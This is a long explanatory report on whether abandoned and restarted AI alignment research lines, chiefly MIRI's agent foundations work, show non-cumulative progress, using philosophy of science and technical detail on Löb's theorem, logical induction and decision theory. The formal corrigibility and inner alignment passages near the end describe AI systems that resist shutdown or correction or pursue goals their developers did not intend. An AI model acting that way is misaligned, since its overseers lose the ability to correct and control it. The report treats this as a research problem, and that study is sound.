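# Abandoned and restarted alignment research lines as evidence of non-cumulative progress

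## Alignment research lines and the meaning of cumulative progress

AI alignment research studies how to make artificial intelligence systems act as their builders and users intend. The field is young, and its methods include proving theorems about idealised agents, training and testing neural networks, and arguing in prose about systems that nobody has built yet. A research line is a series of works that take one kind of approach to one problem, whoever writes them. For example, all papers on keeping a robot from breaking things by adding a penalty to its reward belong to one line, while papers on having people approve each of the robot's moves belong to another.

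This report uses four research lines as cases. Agent foundations is mathematical work on what goal-directed agents are and how they reason. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, set out a technical agenda for it in 2014. An impact measure is a penalty added to an agent's reward for changing its surroundings more than the task needs. Researchers at Oxford, DeepMind and elsewhere proposed the best-known ones between 2017 and 2020. Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of getting a model to report what it knows when the overseer cannot check the answer. The Alignment Research Center named the problem and published the first long treatment of it in December 2021. Debate is a method that trains two AI systems by having them argue against each other before a judge. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, proposed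 it in 2018.

None of the four has had a smooth history. MIRI turned most of its effort elsewhere, papers on impact measures became rare, work on ELK produced a long list of failed proposals, and debate drew new theory and experiments after some quieter years. These histories could be evidence that the field does not build on itself, and that alignment researchers open lines, drop them and begin again without using what the earlier work found.

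The fact that a research line stopped does not settle whether the field's progress is cumulative. In 1906 the French physicist and philosopher Pierre Duhem compared science to a rising tide, in which individual waves run up the beach and fall back while the water as a whole keeps climbing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Progress* (2002) recounts the simile and adds that the claim that science progresses is about science as a whole, so it allows for steps that lead nowhere. An abandoned alignment line may be such a step within a field that is still progressing. Determining whether it is requires knowing what is supposed to accumulate, and philosophers of science have given incompatible answers.

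### Four senses of cumulative progress

*What is Scientific Progress?* (Bird, 2007) argues for the oldest answer, that scientific progress is the accumulation of scientific knowledge. In a later wording, quoted in Dellsén and Norton's *The Epistemic Mismatch Problem*, Bird places that knowledge in the relevant scientific community, so a discovery that one person has not shared does not yet count. Knowledge requires both truth and some warrant, so on this view a community that reaches a true belief by luck or bad reasoning has made no progress. Bird also accepts the uncomfortable consequence that a community moves backwards if it forgets something it knew. Dellsén and Norton add the proviso that it may have learned enough in the meantime to make up for the loss. Bird thinks that scientists seldom forget, but it is an open question whether this holds in a field that drops research lines after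 a few years.

The requirement of truth is a problem for Bird because nobody can know a false theory. Dalton's indivisible atoms, Thomson's plum pudding, Rutherford's nucleus and Bohr's fixed orbits are all false according to present physics, yet each was an advance on the one before. Bird answers that physicists came to know a related truth, that the theory holds approximately, to a certain degree. Dellsén and Norton doubt that scientists hold such beliefs. Scientists would need a concept of approximate truth fine enough to separate one theory from its successor, and they would have to estimate the degree correctly, with good warrant, and remember the resulting belief. Perhaps they do this when they measure the speed of light within ever smaller margins, but they hardly do it with models of the atom. One could retreat to the weaker claim that physicists know only that the new theory is more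 accurate than the old one, but then they would have to remember the old theory to keep that knowledge, and forgetting a dropped theory would itself be a loss.

This difficulty affects only part of alignment research. A theorem about an idealised agent is true, so Bird can count it as progress without appealing to approximation. The difficulty remains for the claim that the theorem applies to a trained neural network, because researchers dispute how closely it does.

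Larry Laudan (1981), in *The Philosophy of Progress*, gives up truth as the measure and counts solved problems. The text is a reply to critics of his 1977 book *Progress and Its Problems*. A theory solves a problem, in his definition, when the theory together with a statement of the starting conditions entails a description of the state of affairs that posed the problem; whether the theory is true does not enter into it. The effectiveness of a theory can then be written as

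E = S − (A + C),

where S stands for the empirical problems it solves, A for its anomalies and C for the conceptual problems it creates, each weighted by importance. An anomaly here is a problem that the theory fails to solve and that some rival has solved. Progress is a rise in E.

Laudan offered this as a replacement for cumulation. Philosophers had assumed, he writes, that progress requires later theories to keep all the explanatory successes of earlier ones. Historical study shows that later theories usually do not. Laudan concludes that full retention is sufficient for progress but not necessary, rather than that science makes no progress. A later theory can lose some old solutions as long as it solves more problems, or more important ones, than its predecessor did. Anyone who infers a lack of progress from lost results has to explain what is wrong with this account.

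His account is attractive for a field like alignment, where much of the work is finding the right definitions. According to *In Praise of Truth and Substantive Rationality*, a critical commentary on the 1977 book, Laudan recognises conceptual problems alongside empirical ones, so a paper that only removes a confusion can still raise E by lowering C. *Some Problems About Solving Problems* includes his claim that the scheme applies, with few qualifications, to all intellectual disciplines.

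The account's main weakness is that it is unclear how to count problems. The orbit of Mars could be one problem for Newton's mechanics or infinitely many, one for each moment at which somebody might ask where the planet is. Laudan concedes that the account still needs clear criteria for telling problems apart and weighing them. Bird also objects that if truth does not matter, accumulating false solutions from a false theory would count as progress. His example is Nicole Oresme's fourteenth-century belief that hot goat's blood could split diamonds.

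The philosopher Imre Lakatos judged whole research programmes, meaning series of theories that grow out of one another. His standard is stricter than Laudan's. Each new theory must keep all the unrefuted content of the old one and add content that observation then confirms. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy stresses that a programme progresses as long as its theories keep predicting facts that nobody has yet observed. A programme that only adjusts its theory after each surprise is not progressing by this standard, however much work its members do.

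It is unclear how to apply this standard to most alignment work. An experiment on a trained model can confirm or refute a prediction made beforehand, but a proposed definition of an agent yields no predictions by itself, and a proposal for supervising systems far stronger than today's yields predictions that nobody can test yet. Much of the field would therefore get no rating under Lakatos's standard, which is different from a poor rating.

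The remaining sense is closest to what people usually mean when they say scientists build on one another. Progress is cumulative in this sense when later work uses earlier results, so that the stock of usable results grows. A later paper uses an earlier result if, without it, the paper would lose a proof, method, measurement or premise that it needs. Merely mentioning the result in the introduction does not count. Among recent philosophers, Shan comes close to this idea. He holds that science progresses when researchers propose more useful problems together with their solutions, and that usefulness depends on whether others can repeat the practice in further investigation. His critics reply that the discovery of X-rays was progress at once, before anybody had made a practice of it.

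A related proposal, by Martin and Irvine in 1983, ties progress to the actual influence of a piece of research on the work around it. The objection in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy is that influence proves a publication moved the community in some direction, but that direction may have been wrong. Dependence has the same problem, because twenty papers can build on one another and all rest on a mistake.

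### Kuhn-losses and the word "pre-paradigmatic"

Alignment researchers usually discuss the state of their field in terms taken from Thomas Kuhn's *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962). In Kuhn's later definition, a paradigm consists of what a scientific community shares, namely its basic generalisations, models, values and the solved problems from which newcomers learn. Scientists working under a paradigm do normal science, which Kuhn likened to solving puzzles, and their solutions accumulate. Occasionally a community replaces its paradigm. Kuhn thought that the new one preserves a relatively large part of the old one's ability to solve problems, but not all of it. Some questions that the old theory answered no longer make sense or no longer interest anybody, and the answers fall out of use. Philosophers call these cases Kuhn-losses. In one of Kuhn's examples, chemists who believed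 that burning bodies give off a substance called phlogiston could explain why metals resemble one another so closely, while the oxygen chemistry that replaced their theory had no explanation for a long time.

So a science can lose solved problems while making one of its greatest advances. The loss is a real setback, but it does not show that the chemists of the 1790s had failed to build on anything.

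Calling alignment pre-paradigmatic means that it has no paradigm yet. According to *Pre-paradigmatic*, a short explanatory page from the agent foundations research group Dovetail, researchers have no generally agreed set of concepts, theories and methods with which to make progress, but they broadly agree on a cluster of phenomena and problems for which they want a paradigm. Dovetail says this is why it frames many of its research problems as finding a definition or removing a confusion.

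The label therefore implies less than people sometimes assume. It describes agreement across the field, and six people working within one line can still share every concept they need and prove theorem upon theorem. Kuhn-loss, strictly understood, is also hard to charge against alignment, because the field has no ruling paradigm to overthrow. If results from a dropped line go out of use, it is likelier that people moved to other jobs or that newcomers never read the old papers.

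### Papers, agreement and parallel work

A field can produce more papers, and gain money and staff, without making cumulative progress. Publication counts measure activity, and since the 1960s people who study science have tried to use them to gauge progress as well. The philosopher Nicholas Rescher suggested that the number of important papers is about the square root of the total, or ten out of a hundred. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats this as only an alleged regularity. Its main objection to all such indicators, including citation counts, is that they leave out content. To know whether a paper advanced its field, one has to know what problem it solved and what people already knew when it came out. Funding and staff numbers are even less direct measures. More funding may promote the growth of knowledge but isn't part of it, and a field can triple its staff while each new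 group starts from scratch.

Consensus is also distinct from cumulation. A community may agree on every point because it has stopped asking questions. Two schools that reject each other's assumptions may each have a long series of results that build on one another. Peter Vickers proposes that we identify the science that will last by a consensus of at least 95 per cent, but this tests whether a claim is secure, not whether anyone has built on it.

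Cumulative progress is harder to distinguish from the ability of many researchers to work in parallel. A mature science can divide its open problems among a hundred laboratories, and observers who complain that alignment researchers' efforts do not "stack" often have this in mind. But work is easiest to do in parallel when no part depends on another. A hundred laboratories can each measure the melting point of a different alloy at the same time because none of them needs the others' results. A proof in which every lemma depends on the one before is entirely cumulative, but only one person at a time can usefully advance it. A field in which a few researchers must wait for each other's results may therefore be more cumulative than one in which many work at once.

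### Ten papers in two lines

A hypothetical field makes it possible to count the differences. Suppose its researchers are trying to tell forged paintings from genuine ones and have produced one paper a year for ten years.

The first five papers, P1 to P5, analyse pigments. P1 is a table of when each pigment first went on sale. P2 uses the table to find the earliest possible date for a layer of paint. P3 applies P2's dating method to canvases with several layers and so separates later repairs from the original. P4 uses P1's table and P3's separation of repairs to assign paintings to workshops, and it correctly predicts a rare blue in some panels that nobody had examined. P5 then tests P4's full procedure on forgeries made with old stocks of paint, and the pigment group gives up after the procedure passes them as genuine.

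In the sixth year other people begin to study brushstrokes. B1 measures the length and pressure of strokes from photographs. B2 uses these measurements to show that a painter's hand stays the same over decades, and B3 uses them to show that copyists hesitate. B4 combines the findings of B2 and B3 into a test for forgery. B5 tries that test on forgeries the brushstroke group painted for the purpose, and the test catches most of them. No brushstroke paper uses anything from a pigment paper.

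Later papers use eight of the ten results: P1, P2, P3 and P4 in the pigment line, and B1, B2, B3 and B4 in the brushstroke line. B5 is the newest paper and nobody has had time to use it, so eight out of nine is a fairer figure. By that count the field seems to build on itself, but every use was within a single line, and no paper used any of the five pigment results after the pigment line stopped.

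By Bird's standard the history is cumulative, because ten true and well-supported findings have entered the community's knowledge. P5 is one of them, since the fact that old paint defeats the pigment test also counts as knowledge. This verdict holds only while somebody still knows the pigment results. If the last pigment analysts retired and nobody read their work, Bird would have to count that as a loss.

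Laudan's approach counts the problems a research line solves and subtracts those that only a rival has solved. Suppose the pigment line solved four problems: the earliest date of a layer, the extent of repairs, the workshop, and forgery in modern paint. The brushstroke line solves seven, including the workshop and forgery in modern paint, but cannot solve dates or repairs. Suppose also that all problems have equal weight and that conceptual problems are left aside. In the fifth year, when it had no rival, the pigment line scored 4. By the tenth year, the brushstroke line scores 7 minus 2, or 5, and the pigment line has fallen to 4 minus 5, or −1, although nobody has worked on it in the meantime. The field's best score has risen from 4 to 5, which counts as progress even though two solved problems were lost.

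Lakatos's rule leads to the opposite verdict on the same step. The new line dropped the dates and the repairs, which nobody had refuted, so it failed to keep the old line's sound content. One may object that Lakatos wrote the rule for successive theories within a programme, and that the brushstroke line was never a successor to the pigment line. If so, the rule applies only within each line, and the pigment line was progressive up to the discovery of the rare blue in P4 and stopped with P5.

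Suppose the pigment group still gives up after P5, but B5 reuses the forgeries that P5 showed could beat the pigment test, and measures how many of them the brushstroke test catches. Nine of the ten results now have a later use. P5 rests on P4, P4 on P1 and P3, and P3 on P2, so the newest paper in the field depends on the whole pigment line, even though nobody analyses pigments any more. Whether a line was abandoned is therefore a separate question from whether its results were wasted.

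### Why dependence

From here on, cumulative progress means that later work depends on earlier results. This definition fits the complaint about abandoned lines. People who make it allege that newcomers do not use what their predecessors found, and they could be right even if the field knew more every year in Bird's sense. An outsider can also check dependence by reading the later paper and asking what would be left of it without the earlier one. Bird's standard would require first deciding which claims about AI systems are true. Laudan's would require a weighted list of solved problems, and a field that is still looking for its definitions, as Dovetail describes this one, has no such list that its members would agree on.

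The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes backward-looking measures of progress from forward-looking ones. A traveller who wants to get as far from Helsinki as possible measures the distance from Helsinki, while one who wants to reach San Francisco measures the distance left to travel. The dependence of later work on earlier work is a backward-looking measure. It can show that alignment researchers have moved on from where they stood in 2014 through the work done since, but it can't show how far they remain from AI systems that people can safely rely on.

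A result may also go unused for decades before anyone needs it. Alfred Wegener's theory of continental drift lacked support in the evidence of his day, but some philosophers argue that it still prepared the way for plate tectonics in the 1960s. A count of used results made in 1950 would have missed this contribution. The oldest of the four alignment lines is little more than ten years old, so any finding that nobody uses its results is provisional. An unused result also doesn't always mean that researchers failed to build on earlier work. The brushstroke group had no use for the dates of paint layers and lost nothing by ignoring them. The complaint would have been justified if its members had spent two years compiling their own pigment table while P1 was in the library, unread.

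## Ways a research line can stop, and the case of agent foundations

A research line can stop for at least five reasons, and the reason determines whether the stop is evidence against cumulative progress in its field.

A research line can stop because researchers have solved the problem. Nobody looks for a formula for cubic equations any more, because Italian mathematicians found one in the sixteenth century and anyone can use it. A line can also stop because researchers have refuted the approach with an impossibility proof, a counterexample or a failed experiment. The refutation is also a usable result, and it is wasted only if newcomers never hear of it and try the same approach again.

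A research line can also disappear because other work absorbs it. Its concepts and theorems stay in use under other names. This is cumulative progress, though an outsider who searches for the old name will miss it.

Sometimes researchers leave for outside reasons. A grant ends, an employer changes strategy, or they come to believe that powerful AI will arrive before their work can become useful. Their departure is little evidence about the quality of their results. Whether others keep using those results depends on whether the researchers wrote them up and whether others can understand them. Finally, interest may fade without anyone deciding to stop. This case best fits the complaint that alignment research doesn't accumulate, because people drop results that nobody has evaluated. Even so, fading interest can reflect an unstated judgment that the remaining problems were not worth the effort.

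A research line can stop for several reasons at once, and different parts of it can stop for different reasons. Agent foundations has at least five parts: self-modifying agents, logical uncertainty, decision theory, embedded agency and formal corrigibility. Most of the people who worked on them had the same employer, so this section covers that employer's decisions first.

### MIRI's changes of strategy

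MIRI made mathematical research its main activity in 2013 and published its agenda for agent foundations the next year. *2018 Update* (Soares, 2018) describes the purpose of this work as "deconfusion", which means becoming able to think about a topic without constantly lapsing into nonsense. For example, a student today can reason about infinity more coherently than the best mathematicians of 1700. Soares judged results by how much confusion they removed rather than by what engineers could build with them, and he guessed that most outsiders would see no practical interest in the work.

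By then MIRI had also started exploring new research directions alongside agent foundations, as announced in MIRI (2017). The new work relied heavily on engineering. Staff wrote software, much of it in Haskell, to test their intuitions, and looked for a more transparent alternative to gradient descent, the method of small, repeated corrections that developers use to train nearly all current AI systems. Soares thought MIRI could more easily expand this work by hiring, because good engineers from many backgrounds could contribute, whereas MIRI had previously known how to use only an unusual kind of mathematician. MIRI also decided to keep new results private by default.

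Three years later the new directions ended. In MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020), Soares wrote that the project had "largely failed", in the sense that neither he nor Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, had enough hope in it to keep their main efforts there. He did not know whether to blame their execution, the difficulty of the domain or flaws in the underlying theory. He was writing about the engineering programme, not agent foundations. The same update names two pieces of foundational work, Scott Garrabrant's Cartesian frames and Vanessa Kosoy's infra-Bayesianism, as MIRI's most interesting public research of the year.

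Agent foundations research later lost its place at MIRI. According to MIRI (2024), the organization scaled back its alignment research in late 2020 and 2021 and turned to public awareness and governance in 2023. In mid-2024 it announced that the Agent Foundations team, including Garrabrant, would leave at the end of June and continue as independent researchers. The leadership had considered giving the team a new focus or making it a separate group under MIRI's legal umbrella, but decided against both. Abram Demski, a team member who had not yet found funding, wrote in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (2024) that the decision process, grant applications and his job search had consumed much of his research time that year.

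MIRI itself was not short of money. At the end of 2024 it expected to hold $16 million in reserves, enough for just over two years. The stated reason for the split was that Soares and Yudkowsky had grown more pessimistic about this type of work producing significant results in the time they thought was left. MIRI's announcement cites no refuted theorem or counterexample. In the discussion below it, MIRI said that its leadership did not have enough hope in agent foundations to keep supporting it, but called the existence of the work net-positive.

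A research approach can be sound and still be too slow to finish before powerful AI arrives. Whether it is too slow depends on a forecast of that arrival, so someone who expects a later date can accept everything MIRI said about the pace and continue the work. Slow progress can also be evidence against the approach itself. If ten years of work by able people produce little, the approach may be poor, and Soares left that possibility open for the engineering programme. For agent foundations, the documents show only that the work was judged too slow, so its team's departure belongs with the stops for outside reasons.

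MIRI's secrecy policy probably did more damage to cumulative progress than the departures. Outsiders could not build on whatever its engineers learned between 2017 and 2020. Soares also mentioned in 2018 that he had stumbled across a solution to the original version of a central problem in agent foundations, and promised a paper "soon. Or, at least, eventually". The paper appears never to have come out. A result kept inside one organization is not yet part of a community's knowledge in Bird's sense.

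### The Löbian obstacle

The problem Soares believed he had solved concerns agents that build or modify other agents. Suppose an agent acts only when it can prove, in a formal theory T, that the action is safe. T might be Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers. The agent wants to build a successor that also acts on proofs in T. It cannot check all the successor's proofs in advance, because a successor is mainly useful for finding proofs the agent has not found. The agent therefore needs a general guarantee that whatever the successor proves is true.

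□φ stands for "T proves φ". The guarantee consists of the statements □φ → φ, one for every sentence φ. Martin Löb proved in 1955 that if T proves □φ → φ, then T already proves φ. A theory that proved the whole guarantee would therefore prove every sentence, including 0 = 1. So a consistent agent cannot prove the guarantee for itself or for a successor that reasons exactly as it does.

*Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) lists the four conditions that the short proof requires: if T proves a sentence, T also proves that the sentence is provable in T; □(φ → χ) implies □φ → □χ; □φ implies □□φ; and T can express sentences that refer to their own provability. The proof starts with a sentence ψ equivalent to "□ψ → φ".

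1. T proves ψ → (□ψ → φ), and therefore also □ψ → (□□ψ → □φ).
2. Since □ψ implies □□ψ, T proves □ψ → □φ.
3. By assumption T proves □φ → φ, so it proves □ψ → φ.
4. That last sentence is equivalent to ψ. T therefore proves ψ, hence □ψ, and by step 3 it proves φ.

An agent can avoid this by giving its successor a weaker theory whose soundness T does prove. But the successor must then weaken the theory again for its own successor, so each generation can prove less than the one before. Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described this difficulty in 2013 and named it the Löbian obstacle. They called the general problem "tiling," where a property tiles if agents that have it make successors that also have it. Their paper also contains partial solutions. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013), a response by a mathematician outside MIRI, describes two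 constructions from that paper. Each yields an infinite sequence of agents in which every agent can justify activating the next and none falls below a fixed level of deductive strength.

MIRI's own follow-up work was directly cumulative. Benja Fallenstein and Soares proved in 2014 that certain agents tile in environments about which they can prove some convenient properties. Soares then showed that causal graphs of a particular structure are one such environment. According to MIRI's *New report* (2014), he did so by translating the earlier proof into the language of causal graphs, which also let him simplify its conditions.

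*Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* cites the 2013 paper and uses the obstacle as a test for other theories. Several standard logics of knowledge and belief, including S4, S5 and KD45, become inconsistent when their agents can form self-referring sentences. Most models of agency in game theory, computer science and philosophy rest on such a logic, so the paper concludes that these models are unsuitable for agents that reason about themselves. It presents two logics that avoid the problem.

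### From proofs to market prices

Stuart Armstrong pointed out in 2013 that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning. An agent that is 99 per cent confident in its successor has not proved anything about it. But probability theory had nothing like logicians' well-developed tools for sentences that refer to themselves. Demski's *Seeking Collaborators*, a call for people to join him on the tiling problem, describes how colleagues supplied the missing tools in two stages.

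The earlier stage was the reflective oracle, by Jessica Taylor, Paul Christiano and Fallenstein. An oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions about what programs will do, and the programs themselves may consult it. This can lead to a paradox. If a program queries the oracle about whether it will output 1 with a probability above one half, and then does the opposite of what the answer implies, any fixed answer is wrong. A reflective oracle avoids this because it may answer at random when the true probability is exactly at the threshold. In this case it answers yes half of the time, so the program outputs 1 with a probability of exactly one half, which is where random answers are allowed.

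Reflective oracles allow agents to hold probabilistic beliefs about themselves and each other. Demski thinks they do not solve the problem of trust, because they assume a kind of prophecy in which a computation can look ahead to the result of any other. An agent can easily trust a successor if it can foresee everything the successor will do. The 2013 paper required trust without such foresight, and called this requirement the Vingean Principle.

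An agent without an oracle faces logical uncertainty and must assign something like probabilities to statements that it could prove or disprove with enough time, such as "The trillionth digit of π is 7". *Logical Induction* (2016), by Garrabrant, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, Andrew Critch, Soares and Taylor, proposed a way of doing this that treats the reasoner's beliefs as prices in a market. If the reasoner has a belief of 50 per cent in a sentence φ, a note that pays one dollar if someone proves φ costs 50 cents. Each day, a deductive process publishes more theorems, and the market sets a new price for every sentence.

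A trader is a strategy that buys and sells at these prices. After day n, its holdings have a value Vₙ(W) under each assignment W of true and false to the sentences that is propositionally consistent with the theorems published so far. Propositional consistency requires only that W make those theorems true and treat "and", "or" and "not" correctly, so W may contradict a theorem the process has not yet published. The trader exploits the market if the values Vₙ(W), over all days and all such assignments, have a lower bound but no upper bound. Its possible winnings then grow without limit while its possible losses stay within a fixed limit. A market meets the logical induction criterion, as stated in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), if no efficiently computable trader exploits it, and such a market is called a logical inductor. "Efficiently computable" can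 mean computable in time polynomial in n.

Suppose the market kept charging 30 cents for notes that pay $1 if some far-off digit of π is 7, although only one in ten paid out. A trader who limited the number of unsettled notes could keep selling them indefinitely, earning about 20 cents each on average. A logical inductor must therefore correct the price. It can do so from the record of digits already computed, without a theorem about how the digits of π are distributed.

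Garrabrant and his co-authors also gave an algorithm that meets the criterion. For any single trader, they construct prices at which that trader makes no trades. They then combine all traders into one "supertrader", which takes more of them into account each day, and set prices against it. In seminar slides also titled *Logical Induction*, Critch (2016) names Brouwer's fixed-point theorem as the tool that makes such unexploitable markets possible.

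For the tiling problem, the important consequence is self-trust. *Logical Induction* says that, roughly speaking, a logical inductor expects its future beliefs to be more accurate than its current ones, and Critch counted among the lessons that introspection and self-trust need not lead to paradox. Löb's theorem rules out this kind of confidence in a later self for an agent working only with proofs. A logical inductor can have it without contradicting the theorem because its self-trust requires less than proof.

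Much remained open. The criterion constrains only long-run behavior, so a market can misprice badly for any finite time and still satisfy it. A computable algorithm may also be far too slow to run. Above all, a logical inductor has beliefs but makes no decisions, while tiling is about agents that choose whether to change themselves. Demski reports one limited tiling result for a decision theory based on logical induction and thinks this area has the clearest open problems for new theorems.

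Most researchers who worked on logical uncertainty stopped prioritising it, though nobody had refuted their work, and newer work on neighbouring problems does not always need it. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024), on estimating mathematical quantities from incomplete arguments, describes logical induction at some length. A logical inductor gives weight to algorithms that have predicted well so far, whereas the paper's estimators are meant to reason deductively from the arguments supplied. The comparison is informative, but none of the paper's proofs depend on it.

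### Decision theory and the return of tiling

Decision theory in MIRI's sense studies which procedure an agent should follow when others can predict it, copy it or read its source code. In counterfactual mugging, a standard example, a perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. On heads it asks you for $10. On tails it gives you $100, but only if you would have paid on heads. Once you have seen heads, paying just loses you $10. Before the toss, however, a policy of paying is worth ½ × $100 − ½ × $10 = $45 on average, and a policy of refusing is worth nothing. Under Wei Dai's updateless decision theory (UDT), introduced in 2009, an agent takes the action it would have wanted to commit to beforehand, so it pays.

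UDT looks like a natural candidate for tiling, since an agent that already acts on its best commitments should have no reason to rewrite itself. Yet nobody seems to have published a proof until Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) sketched several in *Understanding Trust*. They describe an agent by its policy π, which fixes an action for every observation. Some actions modify the agent by forcing its responses to other observations. Every policy has an effective policy, eff(π), which behaves identically from the outside but contains no self-modification.

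Their opening theorem is that if the world is fair, meaning that expected utility depends only on effective behaviour, then the version of UDT that chooses its whole policy at once never strictly prefers to modify itself. The one-line proof is that π and eff(π) have the same effective behaviour and hence the same expected utility, so self-modification gains nothing.

Demski and his co-authors find this unsatisfying, for a reason taken from the 2013 paper. If one calculation fixes every later action, no agent ever has to trust another whose actions it can't predict, so the Vingean Principle isn't met. They therefore turn to Dai's original version, which chooses one action at a time. An agent using this version can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose it must press a button twice, with its memory erased in between, and receives $10 for green both times, $5 for red both times and otherwise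 nothing. If it expects its other self to press red, it presses red too, and gets $5 instead of $10. The theorem for this version needs an extra assumption that rules out such cases. By the paper's own account, the agent then trusts itself only because of a "bold and unjustifiable assumption" that its decisions are good. Demski and his colleagues then look for assumptions under which the agent has to reason more realistically about its own later choices.

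*Understanding Trust* takes its problem, its decision theory and the standard by which it rejects its own easiest result from the older work, but the proofs of these two theorems use neither the 2013 constructions nor logical induction. Demski said in the discussion of his call for collaborators that he lost interest in the Löbian approach to tiling because probabilistic results look strong enough and their solutions less suspicious. Another approach replaced formal proof, while the question and the test for a good answer stayed the same, so the case does not fit neatly under any of the five reasons.

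Others have since taken up the problem. *Working through a small tiling result* (2025) adapts a toy problem posed by another forum member and links to relevant past discussion. Daily Alignment's research notes, *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, build on *Understanding Trust*, starting from one of its assumptions, roughly that the agent knows which later action will be best. The notes show that an error in this knowledge carries through to the final result without growing, and that tiling in the long run requires the error to shrink to zero as the agent learns.

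Löb's theorem has also been used as a tool in decision theory. In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players does better by defecting whatever the other does, though both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. Suppose the players are programs that can read each other's code, and a program called FairBot cooperates exactly when it finds a proof that its opponent will cooperate with it. Two FairBots cooperate with each other, even though each one's cooperation depends on the other's. This is because "if there is a proof that we cooperate, then we cooperate" is provable, and by Löb's theorem "we cooperate" is then provable too. MIRI researchers and colleagues published this result in 2014. Real programs cannot search for proofs forever, so Critch proved a version of the theorem for proofs of limited length, which MIRI's *December 2020 Newsletter* (2020) announced belatedly.

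*Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) uses that theorem to prove that two copies of such a bounded program, DupocBot, cooperate when their search limit is large enough. It also improves the theorem itself. Critch had assumed that checking a proof inside the system takes a further proof whose length grows only linearly. The paper instead proves a polynomial bound and shows that this weaker condition suffices.

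Decision theory also did not depend wholly on MIRI's support, and part of agent foundations has moved into philosophy and mathematics. MIRI reported that *The Journal of Philosophy* had accepted "Cheating Death in Damascus", a decision theory paper by Soares and Ben Levinstein. *Math for AI safety* (2026), written to draw mathematicians into the field, presents FairBot, logical induction and a collection of unsolved matchups between programs as starting points for newcomers.

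### Embedded agency

Textbook models place an agent outside its environment, like a player in front of a video game. Embedded agency is the study of agents that are part of the world they act on. Soares says these agents have no crisp boundary with their environment, are smaller than it, must reason about themselves, and may have parts that work at cross purposes. Garrabrant and Demski set out the subject in a series of posts in late 2018 and expanded the series in 2020. It mostly organises problems, including tiling and logical uncertainty, without solving them.

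New mathematics followed, including Cartesian frames, which describe agents so that the boundary between agent and environment depends on how one divides up the situation, rather than being given at the start. They also yield a definition of a subagent, a notion the 2018 series had discussed. Infra-Bayesianism, by Kosoy and Alex Appel, is a framework for reasoners whose hypotheses may not include the true state of the world, which is always so for an agent smaller than its surroundings. Demski hopes it will also help with tiling for quantilizers, agents that avoid pushing an imperfect goal to its extreme.

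Part of embedded agency left agent foundations because other research absorbed it. In 2018 MIRI's list of its agent foundations work included a forthcoming paper called "The Inner Alignment Problem", by Evan Hubinger, Garrabrant and three others. The paper grew out of the worry that an agent's parts might work at cross purposes, and it concerns trained systems that come to pursue goals other than the ones their developers trained them to pursue. It appeared in 2019 as "Risks from Learned Optimization", and "inner alignment" became a common term among people who train neural networks. A count of only the papers labelled "agent foundations" would miss this success.

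*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) extends the theme to learning by several agents at once. It requires an oracle whose answers match what a predictor consulting that oracle would compute, and proves with a fixed-point argument that one exists. Reflective oracles rest on the same circular condition, so at least the techniques have remained in use.

### Formal corrigibility

A corrigible AI system does not interfere when people try to correct it, change it or shut it down. Soares, Fallenstein, Yudkowsky and Armstrong formalized the problem in 2015. They examined utility functions meant to make an agent obey a shutdown button without giving it an incentive to make people press the button or stop them from pressing it. No proposal met all their requirements. The work mainly produced a precise problem and a set of failed solutions, so in 2018 Soares listed corrigibility among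 MIRI's early statements of subproblems rather than among its solutions.

Work on corrigibility did not clearly stop. Posts continued, and MIRI's *November 2018 Newsletter* (2018) lists one on three problems with a proposal called counterfactual corrigibility. *Understanding Trust* connects the 2015 definition to tiling. There, one agent trusts another when it does not want to modify it, so a corrigible system trusts the humans and is content to let them choose their own actions. This reformulates the problem but does not yet solve it. Demski suspects that a theory of agents helping people who are unsure of their own values will provide a solution.

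Shallow Review, an online catalogue of alignment research, lists nine recent papers under corrigibility. That heading also covers practical tests and channels for reporting bad behaviour, so the total doesn't show how many of the papers extend the mathematical work from 2015. Corrigibility has the fewest theorems of the five parts of agent foundations, and later authors use its definition and list of requirements instead.

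### Who continues, and with what

By the definition adopted earlier, a line is abandoned only when its former workers have stopped and nobody else has continued it, so agent foundations is not abandoned. Shallow Review lists ten recent papers under that name, four on tiling agents and six in Kosoy's learning-theoretic agenda, which aims at a mathematical theory of agents and their alignment. Dovetail works on definitions it thinks the field lacks. The numbers are small, but work continues outside the institution that began it.

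Public money for alignment theory has also grown, though it is hard to say how much of it reaches agent foundations. *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* announced the first grants of the UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project. The institute chose 60 projects from more than 800 applications, in fields that include mathematics and learning theory, and put the total funding available at £27 million. The announcement describes three of the projects, which concern an AI system designed to have little agency, the economics of incentives, and more predictable training methods. None of the three is agent foundations in MIRI's sense.

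The strongest evidence that the old theorems are still in use comes from Kusum (2026), *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles*, a fellowship project supervised by two researchers at AIXI Labs. Solomonoff induction is an idealised method of prediction that combines all hypotheses of a certain class and gives simpler ones more weight. The class contains a best predictor, but a program can only approximate its forecasts, with no way to compute how close the approximation is. An ordinary deterministic oracle reproduces the problem one level up. With a reflective oracle, the class still contains a best predictor, and programs that consult the oracle can compute its forecasts to any accuracy. Kusum uses this to show that the predictor can learn a partial regularity. In a sequence where every even bit repeats the bit before it and the odd bits follow no computable rule, the ordinary method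 can fail to learn the repetition. Kusum's predictor learns it, and its total disadvantage against any rival strategy in the class stays below a bound that depends on the length of the rival's description. These theorems depend on the existence of reflective oracles, which Kusum takes from the work of Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano.

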